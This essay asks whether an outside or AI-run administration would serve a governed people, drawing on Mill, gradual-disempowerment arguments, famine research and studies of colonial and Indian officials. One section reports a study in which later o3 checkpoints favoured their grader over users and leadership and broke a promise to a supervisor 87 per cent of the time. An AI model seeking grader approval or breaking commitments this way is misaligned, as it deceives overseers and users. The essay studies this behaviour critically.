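Mill wrote that one people may keep another as a "human cattle farm", to be worked for its own profit. Such a ruler still has to keep the people fed, as a farmer feeds cattle. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) cites the loss of most horses and mules in the United States after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The paper is about humans and AI systems, but its reasoning applies to any unequal partnership. Once the stronger partner neither needs the weaker one nor cares about it, nothing in the relationship protects the weaker one.

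Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to modern states. They argue that people keep a state roughly in line with their interests explicitly, through voting and other public input, and implicitly, because the state depends on them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff its offices. They think the implicit influence may matter even more, though it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

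One argument for this comes from history. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan were once autocracies, but their need to educate people helped bring about democracy two generations later. By contrast, rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, while citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

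AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the state could raise most of its revenue from them. Police and soldiers can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but automated forces might do neither. Officials and judges have some discretion in applying rules, which would be lost if machines took over their work. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that redistributing the wealth from AI would not restore the balance of power, because people who live on state payments lack taxpayers' leverage over the state and become dependent on it.

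Foreign rulers have also depended on the people they govern. Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian, and when many of them rebelled in 1857, the Company lost its right to rule within about a year. In the first chapter of *Considerations*, Mill wrote that "political machinery does not act of itself" and needs the active participation of ordinary people. He also observed that rulers of large territories had once relied on voluntary loyalty even to get their armies to obey them. If AI can do the work of government, a foreign ruler loses a reason for restraint that earlier empires had.

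This argument also applies to people's own governments, which are the main subject of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Benora's government would also need its people less if AI did their work. Suppose its spending on them fell from 70 to 40. An outsider spending 10 would then break even at a competence of 4 instead of 7. Benorans would still have elections under their own government, which they would not have under Aldmark. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue formally while politicians relied on AI systems for what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. If they are right, self-government would protect people only as long as they kept real control over such systems.

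The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He argues that all the feedback it describes makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster with no serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička thinks this conflict could redirect or reverse the development.

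His objection applies especially well to foreign rule, since a foreign administration is a more obvious target than a slow change in one's own institutions. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. If both views are partly right, Benorans could resist far more effectively while Aldmark was still making its offer than after its systems controlled the police.

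Oil states also show that rulers who live on rents do not always neglect their people. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, Iraq's government employs about 40 per cent of the workforce and pays twice as much as the private sector. It does this to distribute oil income rather than to get useful work done. The transfer is large, although the centre calls it blunt and inefficient and says it distorts the economy. Iraq is weak evidence about how a ruler with AI would behave, because a government with human soldiers and a restless population still has reason to spend money on preventing unrest.

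Some critics expect AI to concentrate power among a few people rather than take it from everyone. They argue that as long as AI systems do what their owners want, the owners will keep control and enjoy the proceeds. Which outcome occurs might matter enormously to Aldmark's citizens, but it would matter much less to Benorans, who would own none of the systems and have no vote over the people who did.

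A more hopeful objection is that AI could make the economy so large that looking after people would cost almost nothing. In the model, an outsider with a competence of 3 that spent only a tenth of its budget on Benorans would match the 70 they get now once the budget reached about 233. With a budget of 1,000, they would get 300. *Human-AI Mutualism* accepts that growth on this scale might leave people no worse off than before AI, but treats whether the stronger partner has any reason to share as a separate question. Benorans would get the 300 only if Aldmark kept spending a tenth of its budget on them when it could spend nothing. And if Benora's own government could have had the same larger budget and still spent 70 per cent of it on Benorans, they would have got 700 instead of 300.

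Institutions might make up for the loss of bargaining power, but someone has to enforce the law, and the enforcer may not need or care about the weaker party either. *Human-AI Mutualism* grants that laws would protect the weaker party if they still bound the stronger one after the weaker had lost its leverage, and that institutions can also help by making conflict more harmful to the stronger party. Aldmark could sign a treaty that guaranteed Benorans a share of its revenue forever, but if Aldmark's own courts enforced it, Benorans would still be relying on Aldmark. A third country strong enough to compel Aldmark would have its own interests, which might not include protecting Benorans.

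### An AI that pleases its grader

An AI administration may not do what its owners want, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far, because of the way companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. A model could learn to do the task as intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. These two outcomes look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

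Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took four versions of OpenAI's model o3, from early to late in a single training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what different parties preferred. For example, one copy's documents said the grader liked single quotation marks in code and users liked double ones, while another copy's said the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader liked, the model was siding with the grader.

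In 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when two of these other parties conflicted with each other. The change was therefore specific to the grader and did not reflect a general readiness to follow whatever the documents described.

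The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it believed these preferences were reversed, it broke its promise 9 per cent of the time. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, which put a model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

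This is good evidence about one training run, on short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two. To check their method, the researchers also trained models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but on three of the four tests it failed to show that the model trained to please users preferred them to the grader. The researchers could not fully rule out that the invented documents had changed the models in unintended ways. Also, o3 dates from 2025, though they cite related signs in newer models. For instance, the evaluator METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

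In Mill's terms, the users resemble the governed and the grader is "somebody else". An administration that had learned to please its grader would serve Benorans where their interests happened to match what scored well. It might cut hospital waiting times by removing patients from the list, much as a minister might take up whichever cause is popular in Parliament.

The minister and the model differ in where their behaviour comes from. Ministers would want to stay in office under any system of inspection. A model's tendency to please its grader comes from its training, so better training might remove it. Højmark and colleagues expect this to be hard, because a model that seeks high scores can also score well on tests of honesty. Mill's minister at least did what served the ruling country's politics, whereas the late version of o3 went against its own developer's leadership when it believed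 that the grader disagreed with them. So Aldmark's government might sincerely order an honest administration for Benora and not get one.

The 9 per cent figure is more encouraging. A model that rarely breaks a promise when it believes its grader rewards honesty might serve Benorans fairly well if they set the scores themselves and could tell good work from work that only looked good. The administration would then have to answer to the people it governed, but Aldmark's offer doesn't give Benorans the power to hold it to account.

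## Famine as a test of the argument from incentives

Famine is a good test of whether rulers who have to answer to their people treat them better. Sen claims that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent and democratic country with a relatively free press. The word "substantial" allows for a food crisis that kills some people, though Sen sets no threshold. "Independent" excludes Ireland in the 1840s and British India, and "relatively free" includes countries whose governments pressure journalists. The claim covers only famine, a sudden collapse in many people's access to food, and not the chronic hunger that India's democracy has never ended.

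### How newspapers and elections might prevent famine

Famines mostly kill poor people who can no longer afford food, while others in the same country eat normally. A farm labourer can starve near a full granary if a drought ends his work or doubles the price of rice. A government can save him by paying him to build a road, so that he can buy food. Sen therefore thinks that even poor countries can easily prevent famines if their governments make a serious effort, and that the important question is what makes a government try.

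His answer combines information with incentive. Newspapers and opposition parties report that people are going hungry, and elections give ministers a reason to act, as Mill's principle of accountability would predict. China had neither between 1958 and 1961, and its government left disastrous farm policies in place for three years while millions died. Mao Zedong later admitted part of the problem. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) quotes him as saying that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below". But Mao wanted better information to make central rule work, and did not plan to let hungry people vote him out. Such a ruler could now get much of that information from AI, so it matters how much of the protection against famine comes from information and how much from the threat of losing office.

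Indian states offer some evidence on this. Between 1958 and 1992, state governments reacted more strongly to bad harvests where more people bought newspapers. When food production fell by 10 per cent, public food distribution rose by about 1 per cent in a state with median newspaper circulation and by about 2.3 per cent in a state at the 75th percentile. Papers in regional languages accounted for the difference; English and Hindi papers had no detectable effect. Ministers could have read about a drought in English, so the regional papers probably mattered partly because local voters read them, though they also carried more local news. States distributed about 15 per cent more food in election years and the years before them. Richer states did not clearly distribute more than poorer ones.

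### When letting people starve pays

An elected government may still lose more votes by preventing a famine than by ignoring it. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, start from the fact that somebody has to pay for relief. If the government buys grain at home, food prices rise for everyone else. Imports hurt farmers, and public works cost taxpayers money. A government that cares only about staying in power will therefore do nothing when:

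support lost by acting > support lost by doing nothing

A government that does nothing about a famine loses the support of the hungry and of anyone else who blames it for their deaths. It loses more support when the famine affects a larger share of the population, so it is more likely to ignore a famine in one remote district than one across half the country.

Autocrats face the same choice but depend on fewer people. Some members of the elite may own farms or shops in the famine area, and an autocrat can compensate them while leaving everyone else to starve. An elected government needs too many votes for this to work, so when it does act, it tends to help everyone affected. Plümper and Neumayer suggest that total inaction may even be somewhat less likely in an autocracy, because it can make people outside the elite pay for whatever it does.

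Foreign food aid makes famine relief cheaper for both kinds of government, because people outside the famine area no longer have to pay for it. But autocracies are more likely to divert the aid to their supporters. Civil war can give a government a reason beyond saving money not to act, if the hungry live in a region that supports the rebels.

Plümper and Neumayer tested these ideas on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. Their data contain 35 famines with recorded deaths, of which 23 killed fewer than 1,000 people and five killed 100,000 or more. Nine of the 35 happened in democracies, which is not much below their share, since slightly less than a third of the countries were democratic. But famines in democracies killed about 43,000 people on average, compared with 82,000 in autocracies. A single famine pulls up each average. For democracies it was Sudan's in 1988, which killed about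 250,000 people under an elected government, and for autocracies it was Bangladesh's in 1974, which killed about 1.5 million.

Their statistical model also accounts for income, population, civil war and other differences. In it, each step up a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with about 54 per cent fewer deaths. The result was weaker on another common measure of democracy, a 21-point scale, where each step was associated with about 14 per cent fewer deaths. This second result was not statistically significant in a simpler version of the model. The finding about food aid held up better. A given amount of aid reduced deaths as much in autocracies as in democracies only when the famine affected about four times as large a share of the population.

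Famine death tolls are inaccurate, so the researchers also added random errors of up to 50 per cent to some of them. This changed the results only moderately. This check could not make up for the small number of famines in the sample, and missing data kept North Korea's famine out of it.

The inequality also applies to Aldmark. If its ministers allowed a famine in Benora, they would lose only the support of Aldmark voters who cared about it. But if AI made relief very cheap, they would also lose little support by providing it. A rich outsider might then prevent famine despite its weak incentives, as long as doing so didn't conflict with its other goals.

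### Democracies where people starved

Plümper and Neumayer point out that Sen and the economist Jean Drèze once listed the 1967 crisis in the Indian state of Bihar among threatened famines that "did not materialize". In a later study, however, Drèze saw "precious little evidence" for the official boast that nobody had starved.

The death toll is uncertain. Plümper and Neumayer give a range of 50,000 to 175,000, based on the registered death rates that Drèze used. These imply that deaths exceeded the number expected in normal conditions by 1 per thousand people in 1966 and 3.5 per thousand in 1967, in a state of about 50 million. The two ends of the range are therefore estimates for different years, and they add up to about 225,000 if both are right. The demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna think the registration data are too poor either to establish a large number of deaths or to rule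 it out. They put more trust in the figures for infants, whose deaths rose most in the districts with the worst drought.

Other evidence suggests severe hunger among the poor. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites figures from May 1967 showing that labourers in the worst areas ate about 1,210 calories a day, while people who farmed land there ate 1,840. He argues that this was a famine by Sen's own description, because food consumption collapsed suddenly and some groups ate much less than others.

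Electoral politics both delayed relief in Bihar and helped bring it about. The same party ran the state and central governments, but each government used the crisis against the other, and the state's ministers refused to declare a famine before the 1967 elections. They lost, and the new state government declared one on 20 April. Most of the grain that Bihar then received came from the United States, and it is hard to say what the central government would have done without it.

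Even 225,000 deaths would imply a death rate about a tenth of Bengal's in 1943. A defender of Sen could say that such a famine was not "substantial", but a claim that allows for 225,000 deaths is weak. Sen's claim is more plausible if it means that democracy makes famines smaller. Bihar is not the only disputed Indian case. Sen counts the drought of 1972–73 in Maharashtra among India's successes, but *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2012) mentions an estimate by the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda that 130,000 people died there during it.

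In Malawi, the government tried to act but lacked the means. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) describes a country with fairly elected leaders and no sign of censorship about the famine. Floods cut the maize harvest by about 30 per cent in early 2001. In August, the agriculture minister warned foreign donors that a crisis was coming and asked for food, and a former deputy minister later worried openly about how hunger would affect the government's chances in the 2004 election. People still starved, and estimates of the deaths range from a few hundred to 85,000. The highest estimates scale up village surveys to the whole country, and they count deaths that people blamed on hunger instead of measuring excess deaths. Rubin concludes that the famine killed thousands.

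Foreign aid paid for more than 40 per cent of Malawi's budget. Donors had advised the government to cut its grain reserve from 175,000 tons to about 60,000, partly to repay a debt. Officials emptied it instead, and well-connected people allegedly bought much of the maize cheaply and resold it after prices rose. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the European Union and several governments then withheld money because of overspending and corruption.

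Ten years earlier, when Malawi was a dictatorship under Hastings Banda, it had a much worse harvest, with maize production down by about 60 per cent, but no famine followed. Donors sent 234,000 tons of cereals that year, compared with 48,000 in 2002. Rubin thinks this difference in aid explains more than the change from dictatorship to democracy does.

That is a serious problem for the idea that elections and a free press are enough. It is less of a problem for the argument from incentives, because the donors who controlled much of the relief did not answer to Malawians. They fed Malawi in 1992 and held back in 2002, and Malawians had little influence over either decision.

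Elected leaders can also deny that a famine exists. Rubin recounts that in Niger in 2005, President Mamadou Tandja told the BBC that his people looked "well-fed". Sudan had a free press and competitive elections when famine struck the south in the late 1980s, but Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too few seats in the national assembly and that newspapers mostly ignored them. The government was also fighting a civil war against southern rebels and, in Plümper and Neumayer's terms, had little support to lose in the south.

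In the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), the researcher Alex de Waal plotted famines against a freedom of expression score that runs from 0 to 1. Among the countries that scholars have debated most, the largest famines clustered at low scores, and Southern Sudan's was the only one at 0.5 or above that killed at least 100,000 people. In the foundation's full data, few famines struck countries with above-average freedom. Nearly all of those that did were in states too weak to respond or hit a targeted minority, such as the people of Tigray in Ethiopia.

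De Waal takes this to confirm that most big famines happen where people cannot speak freely. The graphs show an association between censorship and famine, but countries whose governments censor are often also poor or at war, and the graphs cannot separate these causes. His exceptions are still informative, because in those cases a free press in the capital did little for people whom the government regarded as enemies or could safely ignore.

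### Why famines became rarer in British India

India's history is the hardest case for Sen, because famines had become rare there long before independence. He writes that they continued under British rule until independence and "disappeared suddenly" with multiparty democracy and a free press. According to Burgess and Donaldson, the eleven famines that officials declared between 1861 and 1906 killed 15 to 35 million people, out of a population of about 150 million. After 1906, no such famine occurred in peacetime, although Indians could not remove their British rulers for another four decades.

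This weakens Sen's use of India before and after 1947 as evidence, and his own warning about before-and-after comparisons of British rule applies here too. It does not refute his general claim that democracies do not have substantial famines, which is compatible with an undemocratic government avoiding them too.

Railways probably explain much of the improvement. Burgess and Donaldson compared Indian districts before and after a railway reached them, using records from 1861 to 1930. Before the railway, a year of poor rain pushed up local food prices and many more people died. Afterwards, local rainfall had almost no effect on prices, because traders could bring in grain from elsewhere. The link between rainfall and deaths also nearly vanished. Farmers with a failed crop lost more money, since prices no longer rose to make up for a small harvest. But food stayed affordable, which had a larger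 effect on what people could buy.

In *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, Roy (2016) accepts that railways helped but puts more weight on what officials learned. In the nineteenth century, a revenue officer could visit only a few dozen villages near his post, and fewer during the monsoon. Officers often discovered a famine months after it began, when they saw emaciated people leaving a district. After the disasters of 1876 to 1900, the government improved its harvest statistics and weather forecasts. It also had Famine Codes, which told officials how to organise relief, and it learned that controlling cholera and other epidemics could save as many lives as food. In 1907–08, the relief system coped with a widespread crop failure.

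Historians disagree about how much the relief system contributed. Burgess and Donaldson describe the colonial government's approach to famine as staunchly laissez-faire throughout the period they study, which gives the Famine Codes a smaller role than Roy's account does. On either account, foreign rulers whom Indians could not dismiss greatly reduced deaths from famine by becoming more able. Burgess and Donaldson say that the British chose railway routes largely for military purposes, so some of the protection was a by-product of holding on to India rather than a result of concern for Indians.

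Roy goes further and rejects the political explanation of Indian famines. He says a good theory should use a single variable to explain both why famines happened and why they stopped. Colonial rule fails this test because it continued after deaths from famine fell for good around 1915. The test is too strict, because a famine can require several conditions at once. A change in one of them may explain why famines stopped, but people can still have good reason to want a government with an incentive to act when famine threatens.

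Roy also argues that the colonial state was too small to do much more, with taxes of only about 3 per cent of national income in 1931. But he acknowledges that it spent much of this on its army. Some of its weakness in fighting famine therefore came from its priorities, which are what the argument from incentives is about.

### Bengal in 1943

By 1943, British India had had railways, harvest statistics and Famine Codes for decades, but two to three million people still died in the Bengal famine. Japan had conquered Burma, which had supplied Bengal with rice. The army was buying large amounts of food, plant disease damaged the rice crop, and the war effort was using trains that would otherwise have carried grain. Researchers still dispute how short of food Bengal was. In his earlier work, Sen mainly blamed rising prices and the government's failure to respond, while Ó Gráda and the historian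 Mark Tauger think he underestimated the fall in supply.

Roy thinks bad intentions explain little of this. Agencies gave different figures for how much food Bengal had, factions divided the provincial government, and the police were corrupt. When organised relief began in August, cheap grain shops and free kitchens competed for the same supplies, so people with a little money bought grain that should have gone to people with none. An honest and determined government might have made some of these mistakes too.

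Still, poor information does not explain why military needs came first. The same British war cabinet rationed food at home, where nobody starved, though Britain was far richer and had a much stronger administration. In peacetime, the British could limit famine without giving up much that they wanted. During the war, feeding Bengal required them to give up more, and Bengalis had no way to make them do it. The rulers' better knowledge had protected Bengalis only while using it did not conflict with something the rulers valued more.

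This suggests that knowledge and incentives matter at different times. In ordinary years, a capable outsider may prevent famine even if it has little reason to care, because prevention costs little. Incentives matter most in the rare years when prevention is expensive, and those years can account for most of the deaths. A long run of good results is therefore weaker evidence of how much an outsider cares than it appears. If Aldmark prevented every famine in Benora for thirty years, Benorans would still not know what it would do when it was at war itself.

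### Independence or democracy

Independence without democracy has a terrible record on famine. China's famine was the deadliest ever recorded. Bangladesh lost about 1.5 million people three years after it won independence. Plümper and Neumayer cite estimates that between 600,000 and 3.5 million people died in North Korea from the mid-1990s onward. The government there gave food aid to officials and soldiers and cut off whole regions it did not need for its survival.

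Democracy without independence is rarer, so there is less evidence about it. Bengal in 1943 had a provincial ministry that answered to an elected assembly, though most adults could not vote. More importantly, British authorities in Delhi and London controlled the army, shipping and much of the food trade. Ireland had elected members in the British Parliament during its famine in the 1840s, but they were a minority there, and few people in either Britain or Ireland could vote. Neither Bengal nor Ireland was a full democracy, but both had some elected representatives who did not control the most important decisions.

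Southern Sudan shows that a minority can be in much the same position inside an independent democracy. It became independent as South Sudan in 2011, but rule by its own leaders did not prevent another famine in parts of the country in 2017, during a civil war.

On this evidence, democracy does more than independence to prevent famine, provided the people at risk have enough votes or allies to influence the government. Independence helps when it lets them gain control over food and money. In Malawi, independence did not give voters control over the aid they depended on, even though the country was a democracy.

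Famine is also an unusually favourable case for democracy. It is sudden, visible and fairly cheap to prevent, so newspapers report it and voters know whom to blame. Sen extends the argument to other disasters, such as the financial crisis of the late 1990s, when newly poor Indonesians had no effective way to make their government listen. The argument is harder to extend to harms that change little from year to year. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that 53 per cent of Indian children under five were malnourished around the turn of the century, and suggests that newspapers gave this less attention because it wasn't news. A competent outside ruler might well do better than an elected government at ending chronic hunger, and India's record on famine doesn't show otherwise.

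### Warnings that nobody acted on

Better forecasts would have helped in Malawi. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the United States funds to predict food crises abroad, still reported in January 2002 that the country had more than enough food overall. It had relied on the agriculture ministry's inflated figures for cassava, a root crop that people can eat in place of maize. Rubin explains that both the ministry and the American aid agency had promoted cassava, so both wanted to see a large harvest. But cassava prices were rising almost as fast as maize prices, which suggested that the harvest was smaller than reported. An AI system could have caught this contradiction early by comparing the official harvest figures with prices, provided that its operators wanted to check those figures.

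Accurate forecasts did not prevent famine in Somalia. FEWS NET and its partners began warning of a serious crisis in 2010, but large-scale relief had barely started when the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011. About a quarter of a million people died, roughly half of them young children. The armed group al-Shabaab kept many aid agencies out of the areas it controlled, and American anti-terrorism rules made agencies wary of working there. Donors also tended to wait until a famine was certain. A more accurate forecast might have persuaded some donors to act sooner, but it would not have given agencies access to the areas al-Shabaab controlled.

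Forecasts can depend on an outsider's politics. In January 2025, the US government froze most foreign aid, and FEWS NET went offline for months. The countries that relied on its reports had no vote on the decision. AI could make this dependence less dangerous by making forecasts cheap enough for several organisations to produce, including Malawi's government or newspapers. Satellite images could also replace some of the crop surveys now done on the ground.

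A satellite can detect a failed harvest, but someone usually has to visit a village to find out whether families can afford food or how many children have died. The World Peace Foundation finds that authorities try to block or manipulate the collection of such data almost everywhere that early-warning systems operate. For such data, an AI forecaster would depend on what those authorities let through, and a government that ruled the area itself could also decide what the forecaster could publish.

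Where people can publish forecasts freely, better forecasts could give officials a stronger incentive to act as well as more knowledge, because officials would find it harder to say that nobody had warned them. This helps only if somebody can punish them for ignoring the warning. If Malawians had had a good public forecast in 2001, they could have punished their ministers at the next election for ignoring it, but they could not have voted out the IMF.

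## How officials without local ties have governed

Famine depends on weather, war and poverty as well as a ruler's incentives. A cleaner test of those incentives would keep an official in the same post and change only whom he had to please. Changes of government in London came close to doing this in the British colonies.

### Governors with friends in London

Until 1930, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a British cabinet minister, chose colonial governors as he liked. A governor normally served six years in a colony, while a minister lasted about three, so a governor could gain or lose a superior who was a distant cousin or had also gone to Eton. The economist Guo Xu (2017) used these changes in *The Costs of Patronage* to compare the same governor in the same post with and without a personal connection to the minister.

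Xu's data cover 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966, excluding India, which a different ministry ran. Friendships are hard to trace, so he counted a governor as connected to the minister if they were related by blood (up to sixteen steps apart), were both hereditary peers, had both gone to Eton, or had both gone to Oxford or Cambridge. These are loose signs of friendship, but a governor could not acquire them by doing his job well. If he could have, the comparison would have been confused.

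Governors earned about 10 per cent more when they were connected, because ministers moved them to larger and better-paid colonies. But the same governor in the same colony raised about 4 per cent less revenue a year while he was connected, and spent about 11 per cent less on public works. Xu read the customs laws for part of his sample and found that connected governors granted more exemptions from import duties. Newspapers also reported more unrest in their colonies.

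Xu's explanation is that a governor who needs good results to win promotion has more reason to work hard and resist pressure from local elites than one who can count on the minister's favour. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The costs of public sector patronage*, he writes that the lost revenue came mainly from tax exemptions for the settler elite, the group Mill thought most in need of restraint.

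In 1930, an independent board took over the selection of governors, though the minister still approved its choices. After that, connected governors no longer earned more or raised less revenue than unconnected ones. The reform gave colonial subjects no power over their governors, so an outside ruler can evidently improve its officials' incentives without becoming accountable to the people they govern. This supports Mill's hope that a professional service could govern a dependency better than ministers and their friends.

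The result depends on fairly few cases, because the governor's connection to the minister changed during only 15 per cent of the 729 appointments. Connections also do not always make officials slack. Xu notes that ties to China's Central Committee have been associated with better performance, and suggests that officials there need results as well as connections to get promoted.

A more serious limitation is that Xu measures performance mainly by revenue, which was what London wanted. Colonies had to pay their own way, and a governor who took more from poor farmers would have looked successful. Here the lost revenue was from import duties and the colonies built less as a result, so many of their people probably did lose out, but Xu has no direct measure of how they fared. Queralt (2024) studied 12 British colonies in Africa between 1929 and 1969 and found that development aid from London increased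 taxation, partly because career officials who shared London's agenda had replaced the patronage governors. The new officials served London more faithfully, but this helped Africans only when London's aims matched their interests.

In *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, Xu (2019) found that countries which had more patronage governors still collect less tax today. In an earlier paper, he estimated that each additional year under a connected governor before 1930 lowered a country's tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7 per cent of national income. This is a surprisingly large effect for one year, and tracing it across a century is much harder than comparing one governor's good and bad years. But tax exemptions are plausibly difficult to withdraw once granted, which could explain why the effect lasted.

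### Indian officers at home and away

Nearly all of Xu's governors were strangers to the people they ruled, so we cannot use their records to measure the value of local knowledge. India's civil service allows a better comparison. The few thousand officers of the Indian Administrative Service (IAS) hold most of the senior posts in the central and state governments. They enter through a national exam, and the service assigns each of them to one state for life. Up to a third of a state's officers may come from that state. The rest come from elsewhere in India and often grew up speaking another language.

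These officers are all Indian citizens working under elected governments, so none of them is an outsider in the full sense. This makes the comparison more useful for judging the effect of local ties, since officers with and without them work under the same superiors.

Governments have long suspected that officials with local ties will favour their friends. Imperial China barred magistrates from serving in their home districts, and France's kings did much the same with royal officers. In the 1960s, Indian Administrative Service officers from other states described being asked to decide a case by local colleagues who were too entangled with relatives to be objective. But outsiders are distrusted too. In the state of Bihar, one person complained to researchers that South Indian officers "steal everything and take it back to Chennai".

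Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2020), in *Organization of the State*, tried to measure which suspicion was better founded. They interviewed 831 senior civil servants, politicians, business leaders, journalists and campaigners, who rated 1,472 officers on qualities such as effectiveness, honesty and concern for the poor. Simply comparing the ratings would have been misleading. Candidates with higher exam results are more likely to be posted home, so good ratings for home officers might only have shown that they were more talented.

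Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a detail of the assignment rules to estimate the effect of a home posting itself. Candidates compete for home postings with people from the same state and broad caste category who passed the exam in the same year. A candidate who is the only one in that group is about 23 percentage points more likely to be posted home, and being the only one has little to do with talent.

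Home officers did worse on every measure. They were rated 0.28 points lower for effectiveness on a five-point scale, about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who had not. The experts also considered them more corrupt and less able to resist improper political pressure, and more of them were under suspension at the time of the survey. The harm was concentrated in more corrupt states. In less corrupt states, home officers did about as well as the others or slightly better. Having more colleagues from the same state lowered home officers' ratings, but again only in the more corrupt states.

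Bhavnani and Lee (2017), in *Local Embeddedness and Bureaucratic Performance*, found that Indian Administrative Service (IAS) officers did better when they came from the state they served in. They compared how many villages in each district had a high school in 1991 and 2001 with how much of the preceding decade the district had been run by IAS officers from that state. Because senior officers can lobby for the posts they want, they relied on the first postings of new recruits, which states often assign by alphabetical order or a district's position on the map.

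Increasing the share of local officers by 27 percentage points, a typical difference between districts, raised the share of villages with a high school by 0.6 percentage points. Only 13 per cent of villages had a high school, and the increase would mean about eight more schools per decade in a typical district. Local officers made no clear difference to the spread of telephone lines, which district officials did not control. This makes it less likely that the increase in schools came from local officers being sent to places that were developing faster.

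Local officers did better than outsiders only in districts where at least about a fifth of people could read in 1971, and in states where enough people bought newspapers. Bhavnani and Lee think that literate voters learned from the press how officials were performing and put pressure on politicians, who could move a bad officer to an unpleasant post.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured different things. If an officer pushed hard for schools in his home state and also did favours for his relatives, Bhavnani and Lee would record the schools, while the experts would remember the favours. High schools are easy to see and count, and Bhavnani and Lee warn that local officers might do less for something voters find harder to observe, such as the quality of teaching.

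The officers in the two studies were also at different stages of their careers. Bhavnani and Lee's result mainly reflects officers in their first few years, who ran subdivisions and districts. Xu and colleagues surveyed only officers with at least eight years' service, and found the largest harm from home postings among the most senior, who run whole state departments. Junior officers have fewer favours to sell, and perhaps fewer people asking for them.

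The two studies agree more on where local ties are useful. Local ties do harm or no good where corruption is common or voters are poorly informed, and seem to help where officials are monitored. Neither study proves that monitoring caused the difference, because less corrupt and more literate places differ in many other ways. The pattern remained when Xu and colleagues controlled for differences in development. Bhavnani and Lee considered another explanation, that educated people and newspaper readers cared more about schools, but found no sign of it in a survey. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) has suggested that states consider trying more local officers and tracking their performance, which seems sensible when the effect varies this much.

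The findings give Aldmark's argument some support. If Benora's courts and ministries are corrupt, an administrator with no relatives in the country, including a machine, could be an improvement. But the Indian officials without local ties who did better still worked under governments that local voters could remove. If the advantage comes from having no local ties, Benora could get it by hiring foreign officials and keeping the power to dismiss them.

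Bhavnani and Lee's results also suggest that AI might not replace what good local officers contribute. The local officers' advantage did not shrink when the researchers controlled for whether officers spoke the state's language, so fluency alone probably does not explain it. The test is imperfect, because outside northern India nearly all the officers who speak a state's language also come from that state. But if local officers built more schools because they cared more about the place, or because they had to face people they knew, an AI system that spoke perfect Benoran would not have the same reasons to build them.

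### The foreigners who ran China's customs

In *Alien Rule* (2013), the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that foreign rulers can win acceptance if they govern effectively and fairly. He considers rule effective when people have access to a growing economy and to public goods that suit their culture, and fair when rulers follow just procedures. One of his cases is the Chinese Maritime Customs Service, a branch of the Chinese government that foreigners ran for most of a century.

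The Chinese Maritime Customs Service began in 1854, after rebels seized Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. Foreign diplomats arranged for foreign inspectors to assess the taxes in the meantime. According to Horowitz, in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*, this worked well enough that Chinese officials kept the arrangement after the rebellion, and the central government took it over in 1861.

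The design of the Chinese Maritime Customs Service made theft difficult. Its foreign officers worked out what each ship owed, but merchants paid the money into Chinese banks. The officers reported their assessments directly to Beijing, which gave the government a firmer hold on this revenue than on its other taxes. According to *Breaking with the Past*, a history by Hans van de Ven, the service eventually supplied a third to a half of the central authorities' revenue. It also managed harbours and built lighthouses. In an article for Columbia University Press, *Hans van de Ven on the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, van de Ven says that even Chinese historians hostile to the service praise its lack of corruption.

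At first, China could dismiss the foreign head of its customs service. In 1862, the first Inspector General, Horatio Nelson Lay, bought a fleet of gunboats for the government but arranged for its British commander to take orders only from him. Lay also demanded more power for himself. The government sacked him and sent the boats back. His successor, Robert Hart, told his staff that theirs was "a Chinese, and not a foreign Service", and expected them to learn the language. He deferred to Chinese officials and kept his post for more than forty years.

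This is strong evidence that foreigners can run a large organisation honestly, and that a government which distrusts its own collectors may want them to, but it is much weaker evidence for outside rule. Hechter's chapter *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* defines alien rule as the government of one cultural group by members of another, and takes governing to mean administration. Hart counts as an alien ruler on that definition. But he answered to the Chinese government, which could have dismissed him as it had dismissed Lay. That matters more than his culture, and it made him closer to an employee than a ruler.

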